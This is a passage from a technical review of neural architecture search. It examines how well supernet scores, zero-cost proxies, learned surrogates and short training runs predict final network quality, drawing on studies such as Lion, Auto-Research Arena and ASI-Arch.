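Their most worrying result for evolutionary search came from comparing pairs of networks in the DARTS space that differ in one operation. In 2,336 of these pairs, a shortcut connection was replaced with a particular dilated convolution, an image filter with gaps that let it cover a wider area. The supernet score rose in 94.9% of these pairs, but benchmark accuracy rose in only 39.0%. Among the largest networks, the figures were 92.3% and 15.3%. An evolutionary search that used the supernet score as fitness would favour this mutation almost every time, even though the mutation usually makes the network worse. The problem exists despite an overall tau on this space of between 0.38 and 0.51, which sounds usable.

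Weight sharing also requires a new supernet for every search space, which is hard to build when candidates can have almost any shape. Jeong and colleagues tried a weight-sharing method, GDAS, in search spaces that a language model wrote. It did much worse than regularized evolution on two of six tasks, though they hadn't tuned GDAS's settings.

### Zero-cost proxies

Many zero-cost proxies come from research on pruning, which removes unneeded weights from a network. The proxy called snip is a good example. It runs one batch of data through the untrained network, computes the gradient of the loss *L* for each weight *w*, and adds up

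$$\text{score} = \sum_w \left| w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

Each term estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Synflow uses a similar sum but replaces the images with an input of all ones, the loss with the total output, and the weights with their absolute values. Every term is then positive or zero, so networks with more weights tend to score higher. NASWOT measures how differently the untrained network responds to different images, on the theory that larger differences make it easier for the network to learn to classify them.

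These scores need to beat two even simpler ones, the parameter count (the number of weights) and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input). *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 scores on four image benchmarks. The table shows how some of these scores correlate (Spearman) with the accuracy of fully trained networks. TransNAS-Bench-101 tests networks on several visual tasks, and the size space from NATS-Bench varies only the width of the layers.

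| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| FLOPs | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Snip | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Synflow | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ZiCo | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| AZ-NAS (combines four measures) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

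Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy robustly beats the parameter count both on spaces that vary wiring and on spaces that vary size. In their results, ZiCo does beat it on all four benchmarks, but by only 0.02 on the size space. Two other proxies, MeCo and Dextr, ranked the networks in the size space backwards, and the paper reports those correlations without the minus sign. A designer who used either proxy there without knowing that the ranking was reversed would have selected the worst networks.

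Studies can disagree on whether a proxy's correlation is positive or negative. The 2023 survey reports a tau of −0.27 for grasp on NAS-Bench-101, while Yang and colleagues list a Spearman correlation of +0.48. Different samples or implementations may explain the gap.

The proxies have strong biases too. Ning, Tang and colleagues looked at the networks each proxy ranked highest and found that synflow's were excessively large. Snip and two related proxies gave high scores to networks without shortcut connections, because gradients in such networks can grow very large and inflate the sum. Proxies that compare responses to different images gave high scores to shallow networks or ones with small filters, which take in less of the image at a time.

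Combining proxies should help if their errors differ, but their errors are often similar. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between FLOPs and parameter count on NAS-Bench-201, so a vote that includes both counts nearly the same signal twice. When Ning, Tang and colleagues combined the three best proxies by vote, the result was no better than the best one alone. Yang and colleagues did better with five signals that cover both size and wiring, dropping any signal that clearly ranks networks in the opposite order to the rest. The combination reached 0.93 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.75 on the size space, where parameter count alone scored higher. *Bi-EZP* (2026) uses a language model to evolve the programs that combine the proxies.

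Nearly all these results come from small image classifiers built from similar parts, and the proxies do much worse elsewhere. On a benchmark of recurrent language networks, which process text one piece at a time, the best proxy that Yang and colleagues tested reached 0.31. Two of their five proxies couldn't be computed. Validation loss after only eight passes through the data did far better, reaching about 0.92.

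Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues (2025), in *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces*, tested proxies in einspace, a search space whose grammar can generate convolutional networks, transformers (the design behind most language models) and designs that have no name. Synflow had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a proxy similar to NASWOT had 0.38. The other five proxies, including snip, had correlations between −0.19 and 0.09.

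### Learned surrogates

A learned surrogate is a model that predicts a network's accuracy from its design. To train it, the designer encodes a set of networks whose accuracy has already been measured, then fits the model to minimize the squared difference between predicted and measured accuracy. The surrogate can then predict the accuracy of a new design almost instantly.

Qin and colleagues built two accuracy predictors for the einspace search space. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs were seven zero-cost proxies and features of the network's wiring, such as how often each operation occurs and how long the paths through it are. The other was ModernBERT-large, a language model with 396 million parameters, which they trained further to predict accuracy from the design written as text. On CIFAR-10, the random forest reached a Spearman correlation of 0.66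 and the language model 0.75, or 0.77 with extra training examples made by rewriting known designs. Both predictors' correlations are far higher than that of any single proxy in einspace.

The language model's correlation depended on how each design was written out. It fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the text left out the size of the data at each step. General knowledge of neural networks was a poor substitute for measured examples. With only three examples in the prompt, a chat model with 14 billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.36, and a smaller one scored slightly below zero.

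These surrogates learned from around 7,000 trained networks, and that much training is easier to justify if one surrogate can serve many tasks. To test this, the team fitted surrogates on all but one of their tasks and then predicted accuracies on the one left out. The correlation between the language model's predictions and the actual accuracies ranged from 0.84 on a text-authorship task to 0.27 on a task called Isabella.

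In the searches, a surrogate worked much better as a filter than as the fitness score. Each round of regularized evolution produced 20 mutants. In the filtered version, the language model picked five of them for real training, while the baseline picked five at random. A third version used only the predictions as fitness during the search, then trained the designs with the best predictions at the end. Over nine tasks, average accuracy was 66% with the filter, 62% for the baseline and 53% for the prediction-only search. The filter beat the baseline on seven tasks and the prediction-only search on all nine. Each task had only three runs and the results varied a lot between them, so the four-point gain over the baseline is less certain than the harm from removing real training.

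Yang and colleagues combine a surrogate with zero-cost proxies and a little training. They train about 6% of the networks for 15% of the usual time, extrapolate the learning curves, and fit a model that predicts the error in the proxy ranking for every other network. This takes about 1% of the training time needed for the whole space. It raised the correlation on the size space from 0.75 to 0.89, and the lowest correlation on the four image benchmarks was 0.72. It gave no reliable improvement on the recurrent language networks. The early curves were informative there, but the descriptions of the networks were too crude for the model to apply that information to untrained designs.

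### Why a high average correlation can pick a poor network

Suppose a score perfectly separates 50 networks that barely learn from 50 that work well, but orders the networks within each group at random. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, it correctly orders the 2,500 that mix the groups, and its correct and incorrect orderings of the rest cancel on average. Kendall's tau is therefore about 0.51 and Spearman's correlation is 0.75, roughly the figure for the parameter count on NAS-Bench-201. But the top scorer is a random working network, so the score stops helping the search once selection has removed the bad half.

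Ning, Tang and colleagues found that supernet scores identified the worst networks more reliably than the best on four of five benchmarks. On NAS-Bench-301, where supernet accuracy had a tau of 0.38, only 13.8% of the networks scored in the top 5% were truly in the top 5%, compared with 5% for random picks. Using the supernet's loss instead of its accuracy raised tau to 0.51 and that share to 31.0%. Good networks also tend to have very similar accuracies, so small scoring errors can change their order.

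A score that correlates better with accuracy may not find a better network. Yang and colleagues used each score to choose the best of 3,000 networks from NAS-Bench-201, repeating the test five times. On CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 categories, AZ-NAS had a correlation of 0.90 and its choices averaged 69.99% accuracy. The parameter count had a correlation of 0.73 and its choices averaged 70.73%. The best available network reached about 73.4%. The difference in accuracy between the two scores' choices is within the spread of the five runs, but if the best-of-*n* formula held, AZ-NAS should have gained about a quarter more than the parameter count.

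In the DARTS space, the same team had several methods choose from one pool of 100,000 designs, then trained each chosen network from five random starts. The network AZ-NAS chose averaged 3.11% error, and a randomly chosen one averaged 3.09%. The team's own method, which used a small training budget, found a network that averaged 2.81%.

That method has the same weakness when its top-ranked network isn't checked. On the size space, its corrected ranking was much better overall than the ranking from proxies alone. But for CIFAR-100, its top-ranked network reached only 67.6% accuracy, against 70.1% for the proxies' top-ranked network. One misleading early learning curve had moved a mediocre network to first place. The remedy was to train a shortlist briefly before choosing.

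### How a search outruns its surrogate, and what Janus does about it

A surrogate is accurate for designs similar to those it was fitted to, but a successful search moves on to different ones. Qin and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded searches and having surrogates predict the accuracy of each new block of candidates. They fitted the language-model surrogate to CIFAR-10 networks, then either left it fixed or kept training it on results from the new search. Averaged over eight tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.28 for the fixed version and 0.49 for the updated one. In one run on Isabella, the fixed version started at 0.26 and stayed near zero from the second block on, while the updated version rose from 0.34 to 0.63.

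The surrogates in those replays did not influence which candidates came next. When a surrogate does steer the search, the search also moves towards designs that the surrogate overrates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Janus* with a fluorescent protein whose variants biologists have measured. They fitted a surrogate to variants close to the natural protein and then let a search maximize its predictions. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the selected variants fell to about 2.9.

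The Janus system evolves the proxies along with the designs. A language model writes candidate programs, as in AlphaEvolve, and also writes evaluators, which are short programs that predict how well a candidate will do. An evaluator might contain a physics equation with adjustable constants, which Janus fits to an archive of real test results and refits as new results arrive. The language model uses the errors of earlier evaluators as feedback when writing new ones.

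Janus ranks its evaluators mainly by how well they identify the best candidates:

$$F = \lambda_R (1 - R_k) + \lambda_N N_k + \lambda_\rho \, \rho$$

Here *R<sub>k</sub>* measures how far the best of the evaluator's top *k* choices falls short of the best candidate in the archive, *N<sub>k</sub>* measures how closely its top *k* matches the true top *k*, and ρ is the rank correlation over the whole archive. The λ terms are weights, and the one on ρ is small. Because an evaluator can be good in one part of the search space and bad in another, Janus groups similar candidates into regions and keeps a separate rating for each evaluator in each region. After an evaluator has helped choose *n* candidates for real testing in a region, those candidates' results make up *n*/(*n* + κ) of its rating there and *F* makes up the rest, with κ a constant.

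Janus uses predictions only to choose which candidates get a real test. A candidate must pass one before it can become a parent. Janus also occasionally tests a candidate that no evaluator has ranked, in case the evaluators are all wrong about it.

Liu and colleagues tried Janus on five simulated engineering problems: battery charging, network congestion, an optical device, a chemical reactor and deliveries of perishable goods. They compared it with the same search without evaluators, and counted the real tests needed to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. Janus needed 32 tests instead of 82 on the battery problem, but 40 instead of 48 on the optical device. On average, it needed 59% fewer tests. It also ended with better designs on all five problems.

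On the optical device, Janus's final improvement was 34% smaller without new evaluators and 38% smaller when it chose evaluators by overall rank correlation. On network congestion, the reductions were 13% and 3%. On four of the five problems, a conventional surrogate, fitted to a numerical summary of each program's code, did worse than no surrogate.

Nobody has shown the same savings for neural architectures. For a battery or a reactor, the language model can write down known physics and leave a few constants to be fitted. There is no equally reliable theory of which networks train well, so evaluators for architectures may be harder to write. The rule that only real test results can qualify a candidate as a parent should still apply, and it agrees with what Qin and colleagues found when they used a surrogate only as a filter.

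### Search spaces written by language models

Another way to cope with weak scores is to search a space where most candidates are already good. In Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS, a language model divides its own best design into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight interchangeable modules for each, and regularized evolution searches the combinations. On three tasks, random search had errors of 0.5%, 11% and 34% after 160 evaluations in these spaces, compared with 13%, 69% and 39% after 1,000 evaluations in einspace. Within the slotted spaces, regularized evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks, so the choice of space mattered much more than selection.

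AgentNAS trains every candidate for 30% of the planned time, then fully trains the best eight, rather than using any of the three low-compute scores. Even so, some validation gains didn't carry over to the test data. In ten runs on a language-identification task, evolution lowered the median validation error from 7.5% to 6.9%, but the median test error rose from 1.2% to 1.8%.

The hardware also biases the search. Each candidate had to train on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and within one hour during the search. On one task, a standard hand-designed network didn't fit in memory, so the search couldn't start from it. Jeong and colleagues warn that these limits may favour small architectures. Using parameter count as fitness would instead push a search towards the largest network in the space.

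## Whether winners of short, small training runs win at larger scale

A short training run is a better test of a candidate than an untrained score or borrowed weights, but it is still a proxy, because the designer wants the network that does best after a run hundreds or thousands of times larger. If designs ranked the same at every size, a search could use the smallest size that gives clear results. The ranking often changes with size, but sometimes it holds, as when Real and colleagues enlarged a classifier evolved on tiny photographs and set a record on ImageNet.

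### Why scaling curves cross

As compute grows, a network's loss usually falls along a smooth curve close to a power law. Leaving out the part of the loss that no network could remove, the curve for one design is

$$L(C) = a \, C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is compute in multiples of the search's scoring run, *a* is the loss in that run, and α is how steeply the loss falls. If design Q starts out worse than design P but improves more steeply, it overtakes P at

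$$C^* = \left(\frac{a_Q}{a_P}\right)^{1/(\alpha_Q - \alpha_P)}$$

Suppose α is 0.10 for P and 0.12 for Q. If Q's loss is 5% higher in the scoring run, Q catches up at 11.5 times the compute, and at 1,000 times the compute its loss is about 9% lower than P's. If Q's loss is 20% higher in the scoring run, Q needs 9,100 times the compute to catch up. A large lead on the proxy is therefore much more likely to hold at larger scale than a small one, but late in a search the leading candidates usually differ by small amounts.

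The ranking of programs can also change with training time alone. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, normally starts high and falls towards zero by the end of a run. Loss drops quickly as the learning rate falls, but the network barely changes once the rate is near zero. A program that lowers its learning rate early will therefore have a low loss early in training but improve little after that.

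### Ten architectures at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 language models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They first trained each model to fill in web text (pretraining), then trained it further on language-understanding tests. One design, the Evolved Transformer, came from an earlier evolutionary search. The table compares it with the standard transformer on pretraining loss (lower is better) and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (higher is better).

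| Size | Loss, standard | Loss, evolved | SuperGLUE, standard | SuperGLUE, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million parameters) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2–3 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The evolved design leads on loss only at the smallest size. On SuperGLUE it leads at the two smallest sizes and then falls behind. At the largest size, the evolved network used about 12% more arithmetic per pass than the standard one, so lack of compute doesn't explain its result there.

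Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results to measure how quickly pretraining improved with compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, against 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for Performer, a design whose attention takes less compute. These slopes are rough because each was fitted to three to five model sizes. The training recipe came from T5, a standard transformer, and may have suited that design best.

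A good pretraining loss didn't guarantee good results on the later tests either. Three models in the study reached a pretraining loss of 1.61: a large standard transformer, an XL Funnel Transformer (which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers) and an XL MLP-Mixer (which has no attention in its encoder). Their SuperGLUE scores were 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9. A search that used pretraining loss as fitness would have given all three the same fitness.

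### How Lion got from 20-minute tests to large models

The target tasks in the search for Lion were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks. Chen and colleagues ran five searches from AdamW, each with a population of 1,000 programs, then started another round from the best program so far. In total, this used about 3,000 chip-days.

Of 50 runs, about half meta-overfitted early, meaning that fitness kept rising while results on larger tasks fell, but a long tail did so much later. The later a run meta-overfitted, the better its programs tended to do on the larger tasks. The result of a single search would therefore have depended on chance, even with a good proxy.

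The team chose among the resulting programs with funnel selection, which retests the programs that pass each stage on a larger task. Task B is ten times as large as the proxy, task A, with a bigger model and more training steps. Only programs that beat the baseline on B go on to task C, which is 100 times as large as A.

The winning program still contained lines that did nothing useful. The team removed a clipping step and an arcsine without any loss of quality, and combined three other lines into one operation. What remained was Lion:

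$$u = \text{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here *g* is the gradient for a weight *w*, *m* is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and λ controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero. Apart from the shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount because the update uses only the sign. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because AdamW also stores the average squared gradient.

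On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of one vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain was only 0.65 points when the same network was trained with heavy augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and 0.1 points for an older convolutional network. On two small text collections, Lion reached AdamW's loss 1.5 to 2 times faster. But on a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters reached the same loss with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW, though the Lion-trained models scored slightly better on later tests. Chen and colleagues note that the datasets where Lion only tied were huge and high-quality, and they expect Lion to have no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples.

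Lion was much better than PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from earlier automated searches that both did worse than AdamW on vision transformers. Google has used Lion in the models that predict clicks on search ads. But AdamW is still the usual choice, and the 2025 architecture search described below used it to train its networks.

The update rule transferred better than the constants that evolved with it. The evolved program fixed the learning rate and weight decay, but the team tuned both for each task. Lion typically needed a learning rate about a tenth of AdamW's, and for language models the team also changed the momentum coefficients of 0.9 and 0.99.

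### Ten-minute winners after an hour

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested what happens when a short run is lengthened. They took Karpathy's setup, in which a coding agent rewrites a small language model's training script, and changed the goal. A program qualified if its loss was below 1.05 bits per byte (BPB) after at most ten minutes of training, and the search then minimized a resource, such as parameters, training time or tokens. The benchmark has nine such objectives, with a budget of 100 experiments per search.

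The team retrained six of the winning programs from scratch for 60 minutes. GEAR, an evolutionary method, had found one of them while minimizing tokens. That program reached 0.9593 BPB after 30 minutes. The reference program needed about 47.6 minutes and 76% more tokens to match that score. The GEAR program stayed ahead until about minute 51, but at 60 minutes it was at 0.9478 and the reference was at 0.9295. The other five programs also finished behind the reference, with scores between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

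Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute the lost leads to learning-rate schedules that suited the short run. The GEAR program's learning rate fell to 2% of its peak by about minute 27. In a program from another method, AutoScientists, the rate reached zero around minute 24, so further training had no effect. That program's BPB was 0.9647 at both minute 30 and minute 60.

The schedules probably exaggerate the mid-run leads as well. The reference improved by 0.030 BPB in its last 12 minutes, which suggests that its learning rate was still falling. If so, the comparison at minute 30 is between a finished run and an unfinished one. The team didn't report a fairer test in which both programs' schedules end at the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the architectures would have kept their leads. The original searches also gave no reward for getting BPB further below 1.05, so they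 never selected these programs for final quality.

The team then collected ideas from all the searches into a library and started a new search for the lowest BPB, training each candidate for up to an hour. The agent could choose, combine or alter the ideas. None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but 44 of 56 did in the second round and all 25 did in the last. The best reached 0.9112 BPB with the same number of parameters as the reference. It also had a lower training loss at equal training compute, 2.544 against 2.617.

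The route to that program was not a matter of adding up good ideas:

| Design tested in the one-hour search | BPB |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9295 |
| One shared table of token features, with capacity moved between layers | 0.9192 |
| The same processing block applied twice with the same weights | 0.9349 |
| Similar total capacity, spread differently over the layers | 0.9139 |
| Token features fed in at selected layers only | 0.9122 |
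| Two independent half-width blocks in place of one | 0.9112 |

These are steps from a search, so they don't isolate the effect of each change. The two best candidates differed by only 0.000008 BPB, and each had one run.

Most of the ten recorded ideas behind the winner concern how capacity is distributed across the network, which makes sense for a run of any length. One concerns the schedule, specifically the shape of the final drop in the learning rate, which can be stretched to fit a longer run in a way that a drop fixed to end at minute 24 can't. A search on short runs can avoid some of the trouble with schedule settings by writing them as fractions of the run and retuning them before any larger test.

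The success of the one-hour search is limited evidence for the ideas, because there was no matching one-hour search without the library. The search trained 305 valid candidates for one hour each, so some of the gain must come from selecting at that length instead of at ten minutes. The whole first round failed, which also suggests that the ideas needed rework at the longer length before they helped.

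### Which search methods did best in the Arena

The benchmark compares each pair of methods by their best results on the nine objectives and converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, which average 1,500 for each language model.

| Method | How it searches | Rating with Claude Opus 5 | Rating with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | Several agents that coordinate | 1,729 | 1,299 |
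| Sequential Search | One program, one proposal at a time | 1,688 | 1,702 |
| Arbor | A tree of hypotheses | 1,632 | 1,460 |
| GEAR | An evolving population | 1,622 | 1,835 |
| Beam Search | Up to four programs at once | 1,439 | 1,423 |
| Heuresis | Archives that preserve diversity | 1,350 | 1,281 |
| TPE | Tunes a fixed list of settings, without a language model | 1,039 | Not tested |

Sequential Search, the simplest method that uses a language model, came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The evolutionary method came first with one and fourth with the other. The rankings differed partly because some methods stopped early. AutoScientists, for example, averaged 85 experiments per search with Opus 5 but only 30 with GPT-6 Astra.

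Heuresis, the diversity-preserving method, was rated lowest among the methods that use a language model, whichever of the two models was used. Unusual designs have little time to prove useful in a hundred experiments, and the rating counts only the best program on the current objective. Yet two of the ten ideas behind the best one-hour program came from Heuresis, including the two half-width blocks of the final step. The argument for archives is that they preserve designs that become useful later, which a ranking of short searches can't measure.

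### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design, code and analyse new forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention.

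The fitness of a candidate was

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

The two Δ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, and σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at large values. The last term is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, elegance and efficiency. After about 900 experiments, most leading candidates were on the flat part of the curve, so the rating had more influence on which designs the search built on. The team intended this, to keep the search from optimizing a single number. It also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline, since such a network probably had access to the tokens it was meant to predict.

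| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 50 | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 3 | About 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 12 | 5 | |

The middle stage used a bigger network but no more text. At three tokens per parameter, it tests how a design behaves very early in training, and the design may behave differently later.

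The paper lists results at both 20 million and 340 million parameters for 100 of the 105 designs. The ten designs with the highest benchmark scores at 20 million parameters averaged 43.5 at 340 million, the same as the average for all 100, so the small benchmark score was no help in choosing among these designs. Sampling noise may explain much of this. The small models answered only 500 questions per test, so chance could shift a seven-test average by about 0.8 points, and their scores ranged only from 36.2 to 40.7.

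Loss was more informative, but mainly about the worst designs. The ten designs with the highest loss at 20 million parameters averaged a loss of 3.448 at 340 million, compared with 3.427 for the whole group. The ten with the lowest loss averaged 3.425, barely better than the group. The design with the lowest loss at the small size ranked 85th of 100 at the larger one. All these designs had already passed two filters, which weakens any correlation, so the small test was probably more useful across the full set of 1,773.

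### How large the gains were

At 1.3 billion parameters, the team compared five designs with DeltaNet on eight accuracy tests that had guided the search and six that had not. The table shows each design's difference from DeltaNet in percentage points and includes two human-designed rivals.

| Design | Tests used in the search | New tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
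| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Mamba2 (hand-made) | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet (hand-made) | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues stress that the best design's gain is nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are small, and the best design was picked from five. A single test can also shift the averages considerably. Gated DeltaNet's deficit of 0.58 comes mostly from BoolQ, on which it scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet. The five evolved designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used in the search and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues take the second figure as confirmation that the gains aren't overfitting. A more cautious reading is that well over half of the gain didn't carry over to new tests,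 and what remained is about the size of the noise.

The comparison also used equal amounts of training text, although the evolved designs trained at 68% to 82% of DeltaNet's speed and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text. The search allowed slower designs because it stopped only candidates that trained at less than half the baseline's speed.

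The ideas behind the designs seem to have some value beyond DeltaNet. The system summarized what the 105 designs had in common, mainly adaptive routing of information between parallel paths, and applied these shared features to three other architectures at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA started from the lowest score and is the most similar to DeltaNet, so its large gain is weak evidence that the ideas would help less similar architectures.

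Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, present the same architecture search as part of a broader system. Their table of results at 1.3 billion parameters is identical, but they give the training length as 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. The 30,000 steps and batch size in the ASI-Arch paper work out to about 15.7 billion tokens, which fits the smaller figure. They also acknowledge that the judge's penalty for computationally heavy designs doesn't guarantee that a design runs fast in practice.

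*ASI-Evolve* describes a second case of selection in stages. The system designed reinforcement learning algorithms over 300 rounds. These algorithms train a language model by rewarding correct answers. Ten of these algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used method, on a 4-billion-parameter model. When Xu, Mi and colleagues moved to a 14-billion-parameter model and a wider range of subjects, three showed clear gains in every subject area tested.

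### Fewer candidates and longer runs

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) searched a similar design space for only 80 rounds. Sixteen copies of one language model, each prompted with a different scientific background, took turns proposing designs. Each approved design had 150 million parameters and was trained on about 15 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is over 100 times the compute of one exploration run in ASI-Arch.

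The setup also avoids several of ASI-Arch's weaknesses. The team trained slower designs on less text so that every candidate used the same compute. Each design could take at most 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. Fitness was the average of the improvements in loss, common-sense reasoning and retrieval of facts from a long text, each scaled by how much it varied in preliminary experiments. When the team searched on loss alone, the improvements transferred less consistently to the other tests.

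The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to the baseline. At 1.3 billion parameters, with compute matched to a 100-billion-token run, it beat the baseline in every test category. This result covers one design at one larger size, but it is cleaner evidence than ASI-Arch's because the comparison accounts for each design's compute.

The two searches also differ in how far they had to extrapolate:

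| Search | Scoring run | Largest test | Approximate increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Up to 20 minutes on one chip | Days on 512 newer chips | Over 10,000 times |
| ASI-Arch | 20 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1,000 times |
| Research teams | 150 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 60 times |
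| Auto-Research Arena | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 times |

The size of the increase in scale doesn't predict success by itself. Lion's rule still worked after the largest increase in the table, but it had gone through repeated filtering and retuning. The Arena's ten-minute programs had neither and failed at the smallest increase.

### What testing in stages costs and what it misses

The later stages of a funnel can easily take more compute than the search. By the same six-operations estimate, training ASI-Arch's five finalists took nearly three times as much arithmetic as all 1,773 exploration runs together. GPU time was split more evenly, with exploration taking about 10,000 of the 20,000 GPU-hours, probably because small networks use the hardware less efficiently.

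How best to divide a fixed budget between the number of candidates and the training time for each is an open question. Chen, Ge and colleagues tried four ways of dividing 20 GPU-hours in a search for the smallest network with a BPB below 2.0. Training 60 candidates for 20 minutes each produced a network with 123,000 parameters and a BPB of 1.99, while training 15 candidates for 80 minutes each produced one with 11.5 million parameters and a BPB of 1.06. The short runs did better on the stated objective, but the limit was so loose that the result is weak evidence about how to find good networks. The team draws no conclusion about the best split.

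Retesting at a larger size is a good way to filter out designs that won by luck, since a lucky first score doesn't improve the second. It also catches designs that ranked well because of the small size or the first set of questions, as with the seven reinforcement learning algorithms that dropped out. Retesting also allows stricter checks. At 340 million parameters, Xu, Liu and colleagues altered later tokens to make sure this didn't change how a network handled earlier ones.

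A funnel can't recover a design it has rejected. In the earlier example, design Q starts 5% behind and wins at 11.5 times the compute or more, but a filter that keeps only the leaders of the scoring run would drop it. None of the papers on the searches here reports putting rejected designs through the larger test, so we don't know how many designs like Q were lost. A designer could estimate this by promoting a small random sample of rejects at each stage. Testing candidates at two or three small sizes would also help, because the slope between sizes may reveal designs like Q, though it will be noisy for small networks.

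Filtering the results on larger tasks afterwards also doesn't change which programs the search breeds from. The Lion run that began to meta-overfit 15% of the way through kept selecting programs for the small task until it ended, and the larger tasks could only be used to choose among the results. Using the larger task to decide when to stop, or occasionally to choose parents, would correct the search's direction earlier. But each such test takes as much compute as many ordinary ones, and a search that relies on the same larger task too often will start to overfit that task too.

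## Prediction loss as a measure of general capability

Many searches over language-model designs, including Karpathy's, score candidates by their prediction loss on validation text. A longer or larger run can show whether a design keeps its low loss at scale, but not whether low loss brings the other abilities the designer wants.

As in the formula for bits per byte, each token adds −log₂ *p* bits to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total over a text is also the smallest number of bits in which the text can be stored using the model's predictions, and that existing coding methods come very close to this limit. A model that predicts a text better can therefore compress it further. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per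 token, so it measures the same quantity on another scale.

Loss has practical advantages as a fitness measure. A million tokens of validation text give a million graded measurements, whereas a 500-question test gives 500 right-or-wrong answers. Loss starts falling in the first minutes of training, when a small model still answers most benchmark questions at chance. It needs no answer key, and it lets researchers compare models built years apart. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) estimates, from over 200 evaluations on two standard text collections, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. According to Weights & Biases, the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 preferred loss to task benchmarks.

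The theoretical argument for using prediction loss to measure general capability is that predicting varied text requires many abilities. A model has to multiply to predict what follows "17 × 6 =", track variables to predict the next line of a program, and know who is being discussed to predict a pronoun. Improving any of these abilities lowers the loss, so the measure covers them without anyone having to list them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

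### In-context learning, an ability nobody scored

In-context learning is the best-known ability to have arisen this way. Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, a model performs the task without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) demonstrated this across dozens of tasks with GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text.

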